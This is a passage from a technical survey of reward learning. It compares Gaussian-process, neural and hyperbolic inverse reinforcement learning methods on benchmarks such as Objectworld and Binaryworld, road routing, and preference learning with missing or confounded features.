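Many relevant features make this harder. If two states differ by half a length scale in each of 100 features, their kernel value is exp(−12.5), or about four in a million, so observing the reward at one has almost no effect on the prediction at the other. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for large samples in high dimensions among the main limits of Gaussian process regression, along with the amount of computation required and the difficulty of choosing a kernel.

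### Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues compared GPIRL mainly with FIRL and the linear maximum entropy method. They also ran the maximum entropy method with a penalty favouring few non-zero weights. In the Objectworld tests described earlier, the 4 to 128 example paths came from the soft policy for the true reward, so they included random mistakes.

With 16 or more paths, GPIRL's rewards consistently led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. The researchers then fixed the number of paths at 32 and raised the number of colours from 2 to 12. GPIRL performed about as well with 12 colours as before, although only two of the 24 distance features matter. The linear method did worse on distances than on yes/no features because a weighted sum of distances cannot represent a threshold. FIRL assumes an optimal expert, so it built an overly complex reward to account for the expert's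 random mistakes.

The original results are in graphs, but Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, repeated the experiment with yes/no features and a penalty of −2 instead of −1. These are their average expected value differences over eight runs:

| Method | 10 paths | 40 paths | 160 paths | 640 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIRL | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
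| Choi and Kim's conjunctions | 10.76 | 9.99 | 10.19 | 10.27 |
| Linear maximum entropy | 18.33 | 15.68 | 13.79 | 13.70 |

The linear method barely improves beyond 160 paths, as expected if it is limited by what it can express rather than by the amount of data. The results for conjunctions are harder to explain. Choi and Kim found their method about as good as GPIRL under a similar rule, so the gap here may come from the settings or the implementation, and the exact ranking of the nonlinear methods is somewhat uncertain.

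Lee and colleagues also tried to cover the low-reward states that good demonstrators avoid by adding paths from an agent that maximises the negative of the true reward. They multiplied the kernel between the two kinds of demonstrator by −1, so that evidence of a high reward for one is evidence of a low reward for the other. With 30% negative paths, 160 demonstrations gave a difference of 0.12, compared with 0.17 for GPIRL with 320 ordinary demonstrations. But the results are noisy. When half the paths were negative, the difference rose from 0.17 to 0.43 as the number of demonstrations doubled from 40 to 80. It would also be hard to find a person who reliably does the exact opposite of what is wanted.

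The highway task resembles the one used to test FIRL, but the rule is different. The learner's car can go up to four times as fast as the traffic, but should not exceed twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The features include the car's speed and lane, and the distances to the nearest car, motorcycle, civilian vehicle and police vehicle in various directions. No weighted sum of these features can express the rule, because high speed is good in most places but bad near the police.

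The learners received 2 to 64 synthetic paths of 32 steps. With yes/no features, GPIRL did only modestly better than the other methods on the highway where it had learned, but much better on new highways. Levine and colleagues expected this pattern from rewards that rely on the wrong features.

GPIRL also came closest to the intended policy when it learned from 2 to 16 demonstrations by people driving the simulated car, and it did about as well as with synthetic data. Levine and colleagues conclude that the maximum entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well. But the drivers were demonstrating a rule the researchers had specified, so the experiment tests whether the method tolerates imperfect driving, not whether it can discover a preference nobody has specified.

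### Using the uncertainty

A Gaussian process gives a variance as well as a mean. Levine and colleagues suggested that an agent could use the variance to avoid states whose reward is uncertain, or that the learner could ask the expert for demonstrations in those states. In the earlier table, an agent that subtracts one standard deviation from each mean would assign the state at x = 6 a value of −1.01. It would avoid that state as strongly as the one at x = 3, where the reward is known to be −1.

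GPIRL uses neither idea. To make the calculation tractable, it sets the variance of r given u to zero and keeps only the single best u. Restoring that variance afterwards would not be enough to estimate the uncertainty about r accurately, because the variance is practically zero at every inducing point, including the random states that nobody visited. The estimate also needs to include the uncertainty about u. Dilkas (2019), in *Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, fitted a full Gaussian distribution over u instead of one value. In tests on tiny problems, the resulting covariances distinguished clear demonstrations from contradictory ones, but did not show whether there were many demonstrations or few. A learner would need that information to decide whether to ask for more.

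Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used the uncertainty to choose which two trajectories a person should compare. Their reward is a Gaussian process over features of a whole trajectory. For each possible question, the learner calculates

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward function)],

where H is entropy, measured in bits, and the average is over the reward functions that are still plausible. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is low when the person would find the question easy. If a question compares a trajectory with itself, the learner can't predict the answer, but neither can the person, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

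Ten people assigned scores to eight targets in a version of mini-golf, then used this method to teach a robot to play it. The only features were the speed and angle of the shot. Each method used 15 questions, and five random questions per person served as a test.

| Reward | Choice of questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the robot's best shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | most informative | 74% | 6.9 |
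| Gaussian process | random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | most informative | 62% | 3.4 |

The linear reward cannot favour a target in the middle. Flexibility alone did not improve prediction, since the flexible reward did no better than the linear one when the questions were random. The test had only 50 answers in total, but the differences from the first method were statistically significant. Bıyık and colleagues add that the method becomes slow with many features and that someone still has to design them.

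The best question also depends on whether the aim is to learn the reward or to act well, a distinction drawn in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A learner with the first aim may ask for precise rewards in states it has already learned to avoid, which does not help it act well. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes similar uses of reward uncertainty in language model development. Some methods steer a model away from responses with uncertain rewards, and others select the most informative responses for people to judge.

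### Kernels over learned features

Relevance weights can stretch or shrink a feature, but they cannot combine several features into a new one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) therefore puts a second Gaussian process in front of the first. One layer maps the original features to new ones, the other maps those to rewards, and both are trained together on the demonstrations. Two states that are far apart in the original features can then be close together in the new ones.

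This deep version had a lower expected value difference than GPIRL on Objectworld, in both training and transfer, and was the least likely to speed near the police on the highway. Its largest advantage was in transfer on Binaryworld, where states with similar features can have opposite rewards. For new environments, Jin and colleagues used single estimates of the features and rewards, so in practice their predictions don't include uncertainty either.

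*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the uncertainty and uses a neural network to choose the features. For each state and action, the network outputs a mean and standard deviation for the value Q, and a list of numbers called an embedding. A Gaussian kernel computes the correlation between any two values from their embeddings. The method then obtains the reward by subtraction, as Li and Burdick's does, which avoids solving a planning problem at every update. The subtraction uses the value of the best next action, which is the maximum of several Gaussian variables and therefore not Gaussian, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian.

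The method, called QVIRL, was tested on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. The figure was only 52% for AVRIL, an earlier method that also scales to large problems, so AVRIL was badly overconfident. It was 89% for ValueWalk, a much slower sampling method used as the reference.

Good uncertainty estimates did little to improve worst-case performance in this test. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 the optimal one, QVIRL's ordinary policy scored 70.8. A cautious policy that maximised the average over the worst 10% of plausible outcomes scored 66.9. In those worst cases, as ValueWalk estimated them, the cautious policy scored 49.7 and the ordinary one 49.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

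The choice of queries benefited more. On the grids, QVIRL's queries to the expert were almost as useful as ValueWalk's, and in a simulated lunar landing task they were substantially better than random ones. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no earlier method that gives a distribution over rewards had done. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no such distribution.

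In QVIRL, the kernel correlates values instead of rewards, and values depend on the environment's layout. Bajgar and colleagues measured the quality of QVIRL's uncertainty estimates, imitation and queries only in the environments that supplied the demonstrations, so their results don't show whether QVIRL's rewards would transfer as well as GPIRL's did on the highway.

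## What does a neural network learn that a fixed kernel does not?

A neural network computes new features in its hidden layers and adjusts them to fit the demonstrations, which a Gaussian kernel with relevance weights cannot do. Wulfmeier and colleagues designed the Binaryworld benchmark so that the reward depends on a feature the learner has to construct.

### The reward network

Their network has two hidden layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. It takes each state's feature vector separately and returns that state's reward. They train it with the maximum entropy loop described earlier.

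Wulfmeier and colleagues prefer a network partly because the computation it needs per state depends only on its size, however many demonstrations it learned from, while GPIRL's grows with the number of inducing points. But with nine features, a network with two layers of 32 units needs about 1,300 multiplications per state, roughly as many as a Gaussian process with 128 inducing points. The network needs less computation when the Gaussian process needs thousands of points.

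A network can also learn spatial features from a raw map that records only which object, if any, is in each cell. Wulfmeier and colleagues used a five-layer network for this. The first two layers are 3-by-3 convolutions, which compute new features for each cell from the cell and its eight neighbours. Together, they let a cell's reward depend on the 5-by-5 area around it. This network needed more demonstrations than the one with ready-made features, but with enough of them it approached the same performance. It could not have done better, since the true rewards in both benchmarks are calculated from those ready-made features.

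The 5-by-5 area covers every cell that affects the reward in Binaryworld. In Objectworld, the reward depends on objects up to 3 cells away, some of which can fall outside that area, so the network as described should get the reward wrong in some cells.

### Nine cells and 512 patterns

In Binaryworld, every cell of a grid is randomly blue or red. A state's features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3-by-3 block around it, with 1 for blue and 0 for red. The reward depends on k, the number of blue cells:

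- +1 if k = 4;
- −1 if k = 5;
- 0 otherwise.

There are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Of these, 126 have four blue cells, another 126 have five, and the remaining 260 have a reward of 0.

Changing the colour of any one cell in a positive pattern changes the pattern's reward. If one of the five red cells turns blue, k becomes 5 and the reward becomes −1. If one of the four blue cells turns red, k becomes 3 and the reward becomes 0. The table shows what happens when more cells change.

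| Cells changed | Possible patterns | Reward +1 | Reward −1 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 84 | 0 | 40 | 44 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

None of the nine patterns closest to the original share its reward, but five of the nine patterns that differ from it in eight cells do.

A linear reward fit by least squares to all 512 true rewards explains only 5% of their variance. It lowers the reward by 0.11 for each blue cell, so it gives the highest reward to a block with no blue cells, where the true reward is 0.

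A Gaussian process makes a different mistake. Suppose it knows the exact rewards of 511 patterns and has to predict the last one. The squared distance between two patterns is the number d of cells in which they differ, so the Gaussian kernel between them is γᵈ, where γ = exp(−1/2ℓ²) and ℓ is the length scale. The inverse of the kernel matrix has a simple form in this case, and the prediction for the missing pattern x is

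prediction(x) = −Σ (−γ)ᵈ r(x′), summed over the other 511 patterns x′.

If x has four blue cells, this equals

−(5γ + 20γ² + 40γ³ + 60γ⁴ + 60γ⁵ + 40γ⁶ + 20γ⁷ + 5γ⁸ + γ⁹).

The prediction is negative for every length scale, although the true reward is +1. It is −1.17 with ℓ = 0.5 but only −0.02 with ℓ = 0.3, because the patterns are then almost uncorrelated under the Gaussian process. For a missing pattern with five blue cells, the prediction has the same size but is positive. Giving each cell its own relevance weight would change the size of the terms but not their signs. GPIRL's regularisation makes its predictions less extreme than these, but it still measures similarity by the same distance.

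### The missing feature is a count

The task becomes linear if someone adds the number of blue cells as a categorical feature. This means ten yes/no features, c₀ to c₉, where cₖ is 1 if exactly k cells are blue. The reward is then

r = c₄ − c₅.

The learner has ten weights to find, and a visit to any pattern with four blue cells is evidence about all 126 such patterns. Adding the count as a single numeric feature would not help, because it is already the sum of the nine original features and a weighted sum could only rise or fall steadily with it.

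A Gaussian process that used only these ten features would also succeed, because all patterns with the same count would have identical features. The difficulty therefore comes from the features that the kernel compares, and a different kernel on the right features would perform as well as a network.

A ReLU network can compute the reward from the nine colours with only four hidden units:

r = max(0, k − 3) − 3 max(0, k − 4) + 3 max(0, k − 5) − max(0, k − 6).

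Each unit adds up the nine inputs and subtracts a constant. At k = 4 the result is 1, at k = 5 it is 2 − 3 = −1, and at k = 6 it is 3 − 6 + 3 = 0. For larger k the terms continue to cancel. A small network can therefore represent the rule, but training still has to find these weights or others that compute the same rule.

### Results on the two benchmarks

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared their network with GPIRL, the linear maximum entropy method and, on Binaryworld, Choi and Kim's conjunctions, and they report the results in graphs. In the demonstrations, 30% of the actions were random.

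On Objectworld, GPIRL found a good reward from only a few demonstrations. The network needed more demonstrations to reach the same level. This was true in training and transfer, with both distance and yes/no features. When the researchers added irrelevant colours, both methods still performed well, but the network overfitted slightly more. GPIRL's assumptions suit this task, since the reward is constant over large regions of feature space and most features are irrelevant.

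On Binaryworld, the network did clearly better than the other methods in both training and transfer. With 128 demonstrations, GPIRL reproduced the reward of some patterns in its training data, but its rewards for unfamiliar patterns were inaccurate and too smooth overall. It needed many more demonstrations because it had to learn the patterns almost one by one.

The conjunctions also did poorly. An exact description would take at most 252 of them, one for each pattern with a non-zero reward, and not 2⁹ as Wulfmeier and colleagues say, but using 252 is still close to listing the rewards in a table.

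The deep Gaussian process of Jin and colleagues learns features without a neural network, so it helps to separate the effect of learned features from that of networks. Binaryworld patterns with different rewards were mixed together in the original features but formed separate clusters in the learned ones. Ordinary GPIRL also did well on the training grid, but the deep version transferred better. This suggests that learning the features matters more than using a network to do it, although Jin and colleagues did not compare their method with the network directly.

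### Why local kernels need so many examples

Ten years before Binaryworld, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux analysed the same weakness in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*. They studied methods that rely only on smoothness and measure similarity with a local kernel, which mainly connects nearby points. With a Gaussian kernel, such a method needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of times the target function goes up and down, even if a short formula describes the whole function. For example, a function that changes sign 2,000 times along a straight line requires at least 1,000 Gaussians.

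Their main example is parity, which is 1 if an even number of bits are on and −1 if an odd number are. They proved that a weighted sum of Gaussians of equal width, centred on possible inputs, needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ Gaussians to get the sign right for every input of d bits. For nine bits, that is at least 256 Gaussians for 512 possible inputs.

Binaryworld's non-zero rewards follow the same rule, since four is even and five is odd. The theorem does not cover its 260 zeros, but the formula for the inverse kernel matrix gives a similar result. In an exact representation without a constant term, the coefficient of the Gaussian at pattern x is proportional to Σ (−γ)ᵈ r(x′), where the sum now includes x itself. All the non-zero terms in this sum have the same sign, so no coefficient is zero and the representation needs all 512 Gaussians. An approximate reward can use fewer and may still produce good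 behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues also report that d + 1 Gaussians are enough for parity if their centres don't have to be possible inputs. The squared distance from a pattern to the point (c, c, …, c) is k(1 − c)² + (9 − k)c², which depends only on the number of blue cells k. Ten Gaussians centred on such points can therefore represent any reward that depends only on this count, including Binaryworld's. GPIRL cannot use this solution because its inducing points are the feature vectors of actual states.

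### When does a network behave like a kernel?

A neural network can learn features, but it does not always do so. In the lazy regime, the tangent kernel stays fixed during training, as in very wide networks with the usual scaling. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the hidden features and the tangent kernel change with the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that scaling down a finite network's output encourages feature learning, and scaling it up makes training lazy.

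According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the rich regime can reduce the data needed when the initial kernel fits the task poorly. This is most likely when the target depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) notes that kernel methods do not adapt to such targets. The blue count, a sum of nine inputs, is one such combination.

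*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves that learned features can have an advantage over fixed ones whatever the distribution of inputs. In the paper's task, the input has m blocks of m² bits, each block has its own conjunction, and the answer is yes if at least one conjunction is satisfied. Any fixed set of features that allows a linear rule for every such task must be exponentially large in m. A two-layer ReLU network learns the task in time that grows more slowly, roughly as exp(m^(2/3)).

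In the proof, some hidden units approximately count the active bits in a particular set after one training step, because their input is close to a constant minus that number. A second stage combines these counts linearly. But the training procedure adds carefully chosen noise, the network's connections already separate the blocks, and the advantage is guaranteed only for large m. The network is also trained on the correct answers, which a reward learner does not have.

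Other results show that feature learning is not always an improvement:

- Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, found that one training step improves prediction only if the inputs vary strongly in a direction related to the target. It gives no advantage when they vary equally in all directions, as Binaryworld's independent colours do. However, their networks are linear and take only one step.
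- *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that on image tasks, fully connected networks tend to do better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks usually do better when they learn features.
- In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), the better regime depended on both the data and the architecture. In one comparison, the error fell with the number of examples p as p^(−1/2) with feature learning and p^(−1/3) with lazy training. To cut the error to a tenth, the first would need 100 times as much data and the second 1,000 times as much.

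Kernels can also benefit from features that a network has learned. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) derives kernels from networks in the rich regime, and these kernels predicted better on benchmark data than the fixed kernels of lazy networks. Wulfmeier and colleagues showed that their network generalised across Binaryworld patterns, but they did not measure how its features changed during training, so the explanation that it learned to count is an inference.

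A network that learns a rule over nine cells may not learn a similar rule over many more. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), a network with three hidden layers learned to label training images by whether they contained an even or odd number of black dots, but it did no better than guessing on new images. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a noisy form of gradient descent fails to train a one-hidden-layer ReLU network to learn any particular even-or-odd rule, or parity, above some minimum size.

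Binaryworld is easier than parity because each cell carries a little information on its own. If a cell is blue, the average reward over all possible patterns is −0.055, and if it is red, the average is +0.055. Under parity, both averages are 0, so a learner gains nothing from looking at one cell at a time. The failures on parity therefore suggest that rules that depend on many features at once may be hard to learn, but they do not predict what would happen in a larger Binaryworld.

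### What theory guarantees for neural rewards

When outcomes are certain, linear rewards have a guarantee against poor local optima that neural rewards lack. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* recovers a version of this guarantee for very wide networks. In each round, its algorithm updates the estimated action values once and the reward once, instead of solving the whole planning problem. The paper proves that the algorithm approaches the highest possible likelihood as the number of rounds and the width of the network go to infinity.

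The proof assumes that:

- the networks for the reward and the action values each have one hidden layer of ReLUs, with output weights that stay at random values of +1 or −1;
- all feature vectors have length 1, and the number of actions is finite;
- under any policy, the agent's distribution over states settles down quickly, whatever its starting state;
- updates to the action values bring different estimates closer together;
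- the feature vectors are not concentrated near any plane through the origin.

The argument uses the linear approximation mentioned earlier. With m hidden units, the objective is concave, and so has no poor local maximum, up to an error that shrinks like 1/√m. But the approximation keeps the features fixed, so the guarantee covers networks that behave like kernels and does not establish whether training would find a new feature such as the blue count. Finite widths remain an open problem.

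A reward that maximises the likelihood may also differ from the true one, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The paper states that its method can recover the true reward if the reward of one action is known, but its bound for this is on the difference in likelihood. The number of demonstrations the bound requires falls with the square of the network's width. For a likelihood gap of 0.1, 95% confidence, γ = 0.9 and 1,000 hidden units, the formula gives 0.07 demonstrations, which can hardly be a realistic estimate of how much evidence a learner needs about someone's preferences.

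The experiments are more encouraging. They used ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which do not meet the theorem's conditions. Training used one expert trajectory for each of four simulated robots. The learned behaviour scored 5,075 on a running task, against the expert's 5,098, and 4,920 on a four-legged robot, against the expert's 5,926. These scores measure imitation in the training environment, so they do not show how well the rewards would transfer.

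### A better fit with a worse reward

Li and Burdick observed overfitting on a 5-by-5 Objectworld with two objects. They measured accuracy by the correlation between the learned and true rewards, which more demonstrations did not always raise. During training, the correlation peaked and then fell to a stable lower value while the likelihood of the demonstrations kept increasing, because the network was fitting chance details of the observed paths.

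They suggest stopping training early. In a simulation, the true reward is known and can be used to choose when to stop, but a learner with real demonstrations would need some other signal. The test is also severe, with a five-layer network and only 25 states. Their network represents the reward plus the discounted future value, so the pattern might be weaker in a network that represents the reward alone.

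*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) describes a further problem with learning neural rewards from small datasets. The maximum entropy gradient uses the expert's average of ∂r/∂θ. With a linear reward, the learner calculates this average once, but with a network it changes at every update. A few demonstrations may estimate it well at one update and poorly at the next. In the paper's Objectworld tests with neural rewards, all the methods did badly when data were scarce.

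### Changing the distance instead

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a much smaller nonlinear reward. The learner fits a single point θ in feature space, and the reward falls with the distance d from it:

r(s) = −½ d(f(s), θ)².

There is one parameter for each feature. The distance can be the ordinary (Euclidean) one or a distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with its radius. With a curvature of −1, the hyperbolic distance is

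d = arcosh(θ₀f₀ − θ · f), with f₀ = √(1 + ‖f‖²) and θ₀ = √(1 + ‖θ‖²),

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine.

The curvature makes the effect of one feature depend on the others, as Objectworld requires. For example, suppose the only features are the distances to colours 1 and 2, where "near" means 1 cell and "far" means 8 cells, and θ = (1.4, 1.0).

| Colour 1 | Colour 2 | True reward | Hyperbolic reward |
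|---|---|---|---|
| near | near | +1 | −0.05 |
| far | far | 0 | −1.80 |
| far | near | 0 | −2.11 |
| near | far | −1 | −3.38 |

The order is right except for a small difference between the two cells with a true reward of 0. Neither a linear reward nor one based on Euclidean distance can produce this order. Both are sums of separate terms for each feature, so the rewards in the first two rows must have the same total as those in the last two, but the true totals are 1 and −1. The hyperbolic reward still changes gradually, so it cannot reproduce the sharp edges of the true rule.

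Rusu and colleagues tested hyperbolic rewards with curvatures of −1 and −4 on 32-by-32 Objectworlds, with 16 repeats per condition. Both had a lower expected value difference than the linear reward, the Euclidean version and a neural network like that of Wulfmeier and colleagues, in training and in transfer. They continued to do better as the number of objects rose to 50. The comparison leaves out Gaussian processes, which did better than the network in the 2015 tests when there were few demonstrations, so it does not show that the hyperbolic reward is the best choice for small datasets.

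The derivation for the Euclidean version contains a questionable step. Expanding the squared distance gives

r(s) = θ · f(s) − ½‖f(s)‖² − ½‖θ‖²,

and Rusu and colleagues drop ‖f(s)‖² as a constant. That is harmless in the part of the loss that covers the expert's recorded states, because those states don't change with θ. But ‖f(s)‖² differs between states, so it must stay in the policy and in the normalising constant Z. For example, let θ = (1, 0). The states with features (1, 0) and (3, 0) should have rewards of 0 and −2. Without the term, their rewards are 0.5 and 2.5, which reverses the preference. What remains is a linear reward plus a constant. The published gradient is correct if the program that computes the policy uses the full distance, but the paper does not make this clear.

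The hyperbolic version keeps the full distance but uses an approximate gradient. The exact gradient weights each state by d/sinh(d), and the researchers drop the division by sinh(d) because it makes the contribution of distant states vanish. A state at distance 5 then has five times the weight of a state at distance 1, instead of about a thirteenth. Training with this rule is not guaranteed to reach the most likely reward. The measured performance is still valid, but it reflects both the reward and the altered training rule.

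The other test used visitors' paths through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The 15 features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. The hyperbolic reward therefore had 15 parameters, while the neural network had 1,601. With curvature −4, the hyperbolic reward gave the smallest errors in predicting visitors' positions along the way and their final positions.

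However, the study used only 26 paths: 18 for training, four for validation and four for testing. One unusual visitor could account for a quarter of the test result. Eighteen paths are also very little data for training a network with 1,601 weights. The result therefore supports using a small model here but doesn't show which model would do better with thousands of visitors.

Rusu and colleagues also examined how strongly each pair of exhibits interacts in the learned reward, and compared this with how often visitors who came close to one exhibit also came close to the other. Across the 78 pairs, the correlation was 0.52 for the hyperbolic reward with curvature −4 and 0.21 for the network. Only the first was statistically significant after correcting for each exhibit appearing in 12 pairs. They report correlations of −0.07 for the linear reward and 0.08 for the Euclidean reward as evidence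 of no relationship. But both rewards add up separate terms for each feature, so every interaction should be exactly zero, and these correlations presumably reflect rounding errors.

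## What happens when similar features do not mean similar rewards?

If the features leave out something people care about, two states can have the same feature vector but different true rewards. Neither a more flexible function g nor more demonstrations can separate them.

When states with similar features have different rewards, training settles on a compromise. Suppose a road map labels 100 segments as private, and 99 of the labels are right. Drivers never use those 99 segments, but the last one is open, and 80% of the trips that could use it do. The same number of trips could use each segment, and the model currently predicts that 2% of them will. The error is +0.78 on the open segment and −0.02 on each of the others. If a single weight sets the reward of private roads, its gradient is the sum of the errors, 0.78 − 99 × 0.02 = −1.20. The learner therefore lowers the weight, and its prediction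 for the open segment gets worse.

### Corrections for single road segments

The road data in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* contain a case like this. A road in Nottingham has a gate that never closes, and because of the gate, the map wrongly labels the road as private property. Routes based on the map's features avoid it and take a long, narrow detour. Barnes and colleagues solved the problem by adding a separate correction c(e) for each edge e, where an edge is a move from one road segment to the next:

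r(e) = g(f(e)) + c(e).

The features f(e) include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Every correction starts at 0, and a penalty on its absolute value pulls it back towards 0. An error on the gated road can now change that road's correction, while the weight for private roads stays low. Training gave the gated road a large positive correction. It gave a large negative correction to a road in Spokane that the map wrongly showed as open to cars. These corrections were among the largest in their regions, so they are not typical.

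Barnes and colleagues compared four types of reward on driving trips in nine metropolitan areas. All four started from a hand-tuned formula that combines travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. On its own, this formula predicted 42.7% of routes correctly.

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Correct routes | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 3.93 |
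| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| Edge corrections | 360 million | 49.3% | 26.7 |
| Neural network and edge corrections | 360 million | 50.3% | 2.88 |

The highest-reward route counts as correct only if it matches the driver's route exactly. The training algorithm in all four rows is receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP). It assumes that drivers consider all possible paths for the next few moves, as in the maximum entropy model, and only the best path after that. With a horizon of ten moves, RHIP trained 70% faster than the maximum entropy method. But the choice of algorithm had little effect on accuracy. With a linear reward, the maximum entropy method got 45.2% of routes right and RHIP got 45.5%.

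Replacing the linear reward with a network added only 0.7 percentage points, while edge corrections without a network improved on the linear reward by 3.7 points. These results are consistent with many of the remaining errors coming from information missing from the features. However, the network had only two hidden layers of 18 units in each region, so a larger one might have gained more. The corrections can also account for anything specific to a place, such as a pleasant view or an awkward junction, so the improvement does not show how common map errors are.

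### Good routes with bad probabilities

The edge corrections alone predict routes well but estimate their probabilities very badly. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log P over the routes that drivers took, so lower is better. The linear reward scores 3.93, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the driver's route. The edge corrections alone score 26.7, which corresponds to a probability of two or three in a trillion.

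Barnes and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their training settings suggest that the scale of the rewards causes it. Suppose 70% of drivers take route 1 and the rest take route 2, and the model's reward is 60 higher for route 1 than for route 2. The model gives route 2 a probability of about e⁻⁶⁰, so the average negative log-likelihood is 0.3 × 60 = 18. Dividing all rewards by 60 reduces the gap to 1 and the negative log-likelihood to 0.61. Route 1 still has the higher reward, so the accuracy stays at 70%.

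A linear reward or a network can rescale the rewards of every edge by changing a few weights. Edge corrections would have to change each edge separately, but the penalty discourages such changes and quiet roads have little data, so the corrections probably keep the scale of the hand-tuned formula. Dividing all rewards by a single number, the softmax temperature, could also fix the scale, but Barnes and colleagues list settings only from 10 to 30.

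Two results support this explanation. With edge corrections alone, the negative log-likelihood was between 26.7 and 26.9 for each of three algorithms, so the form of the reward is a more likely cause than the training method. Adding a network reduced the negative log-likelihood to 2.88. But a network does not guarantee good probabilities, since the worldwide model also combined edge corrections with a network and scored 8.19.

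The scale doesn't affect which route an app recommends as best, but it would matter to a city that wanted to predict how many drivers will use each road.

### When a near-table is enough

A reward with one parameter per edge is almost a table. It works here because the map is fixed and the training and test trips use the same roads, since Barnes and colleagues collected the trips over two weeks and split them by date. These conditions rarely hold elsewhere.

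There is also enough data. The 110 million training trips contain about 100 segments each, or an average of about 55 visits for each of the 200 million segments, whereas sixteen paths in Objectworld provide one visit for every eight cells.

Many quiet roads have hardly any visits, so their correction stays near 0 and their reward comes from the hand-tuned formula or the network.

The corrections cannot help on a new road or in a new region, because no trips have trained them there. They can also become outdated. If someone locked the Nottingham gate, its positive correction would keep sending drivers there until it was retrained on enough new trips. Large corrections are therefore also useful as a list of places where the map needs checking.

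### Information that changes over time

Another of the largest corrections was for a road in Syracuse that is sometimes closed. A single number can represent how good the road is on average, but not whether it is open on a given day.

Earlier observations may supply the missing information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, replace the current observation with a belief b, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. The reward is the average over hidden states:

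r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a).

Suppose a closed road has a reward of −10 and an open road has a reward of 0. Two drivers are at the same junction with the same view. One passed a warning sign and believes the road is closed with probability 0.9, so the expected reward is −9. The other saw no sign and believes it is closed with probability 0.05, so the expected reward is −0.5. A reward function based only on the current observation would give both drivers the same reward.

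The learner has to estimate how hidden states change and what observations they produce. Zolnouri and Cayci prove an error bound in which one part shrinks as people compare more trajectories. Another part depends on errors in the estimated dynamics, and more comparisons do not reduce it.

The proof requires the influence of past states to fade quickly. For example, if the observations from any two hidden states overlap by half, the next-state distributions from any two states must overlap by more than 60%. A road that stays closed all day would violate this condition. The guarantee therefore covers environments where history matters relatively little, although the method may also work in others.

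A learned reward can fail when a feature is missing, even if the agent does not need that feature to act well. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot that feeds a person with a spoon. When the reward network received all the relevant features, an agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without the features that describe where the food is, the success rate was 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food. In place of the missing information, the reward network gave weight to a joint angle and other features that have no effect on the true reward.

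### Features that go along with reward

Even if the features include everything that matters, the data may not show which of them matter. Suppose a person always prefers the larger of two boxes, and in every comparison the larger box is red and the smaller is blue. Let the size feature be 1 for large and 0 for small, and the colour feature 1 for red and 0 for blue. The difference in reward between the boxes is w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on size and colour. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) explain the choices equally well, and a penalty on squared weights selects (1, 1). A large blue box and a small red one then have the same reward, although the person would prefer the large one.

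Causal confusion occurs when a learned reward depends on a feature that only accompanies what people want. Tien and colleagues studied this with a simulated arm that reaches for a target, the feeding robot, and a robot that scratches an itch. They recorded 324 trajectories from a good policy with varying amounts of random noise, and used the true reward to label the preferred trajectory in all 52,326 pairs. They then trained a reward network with two hidden layers on these preferences, and trained an agent on the learned reward.

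| Task | Correct on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
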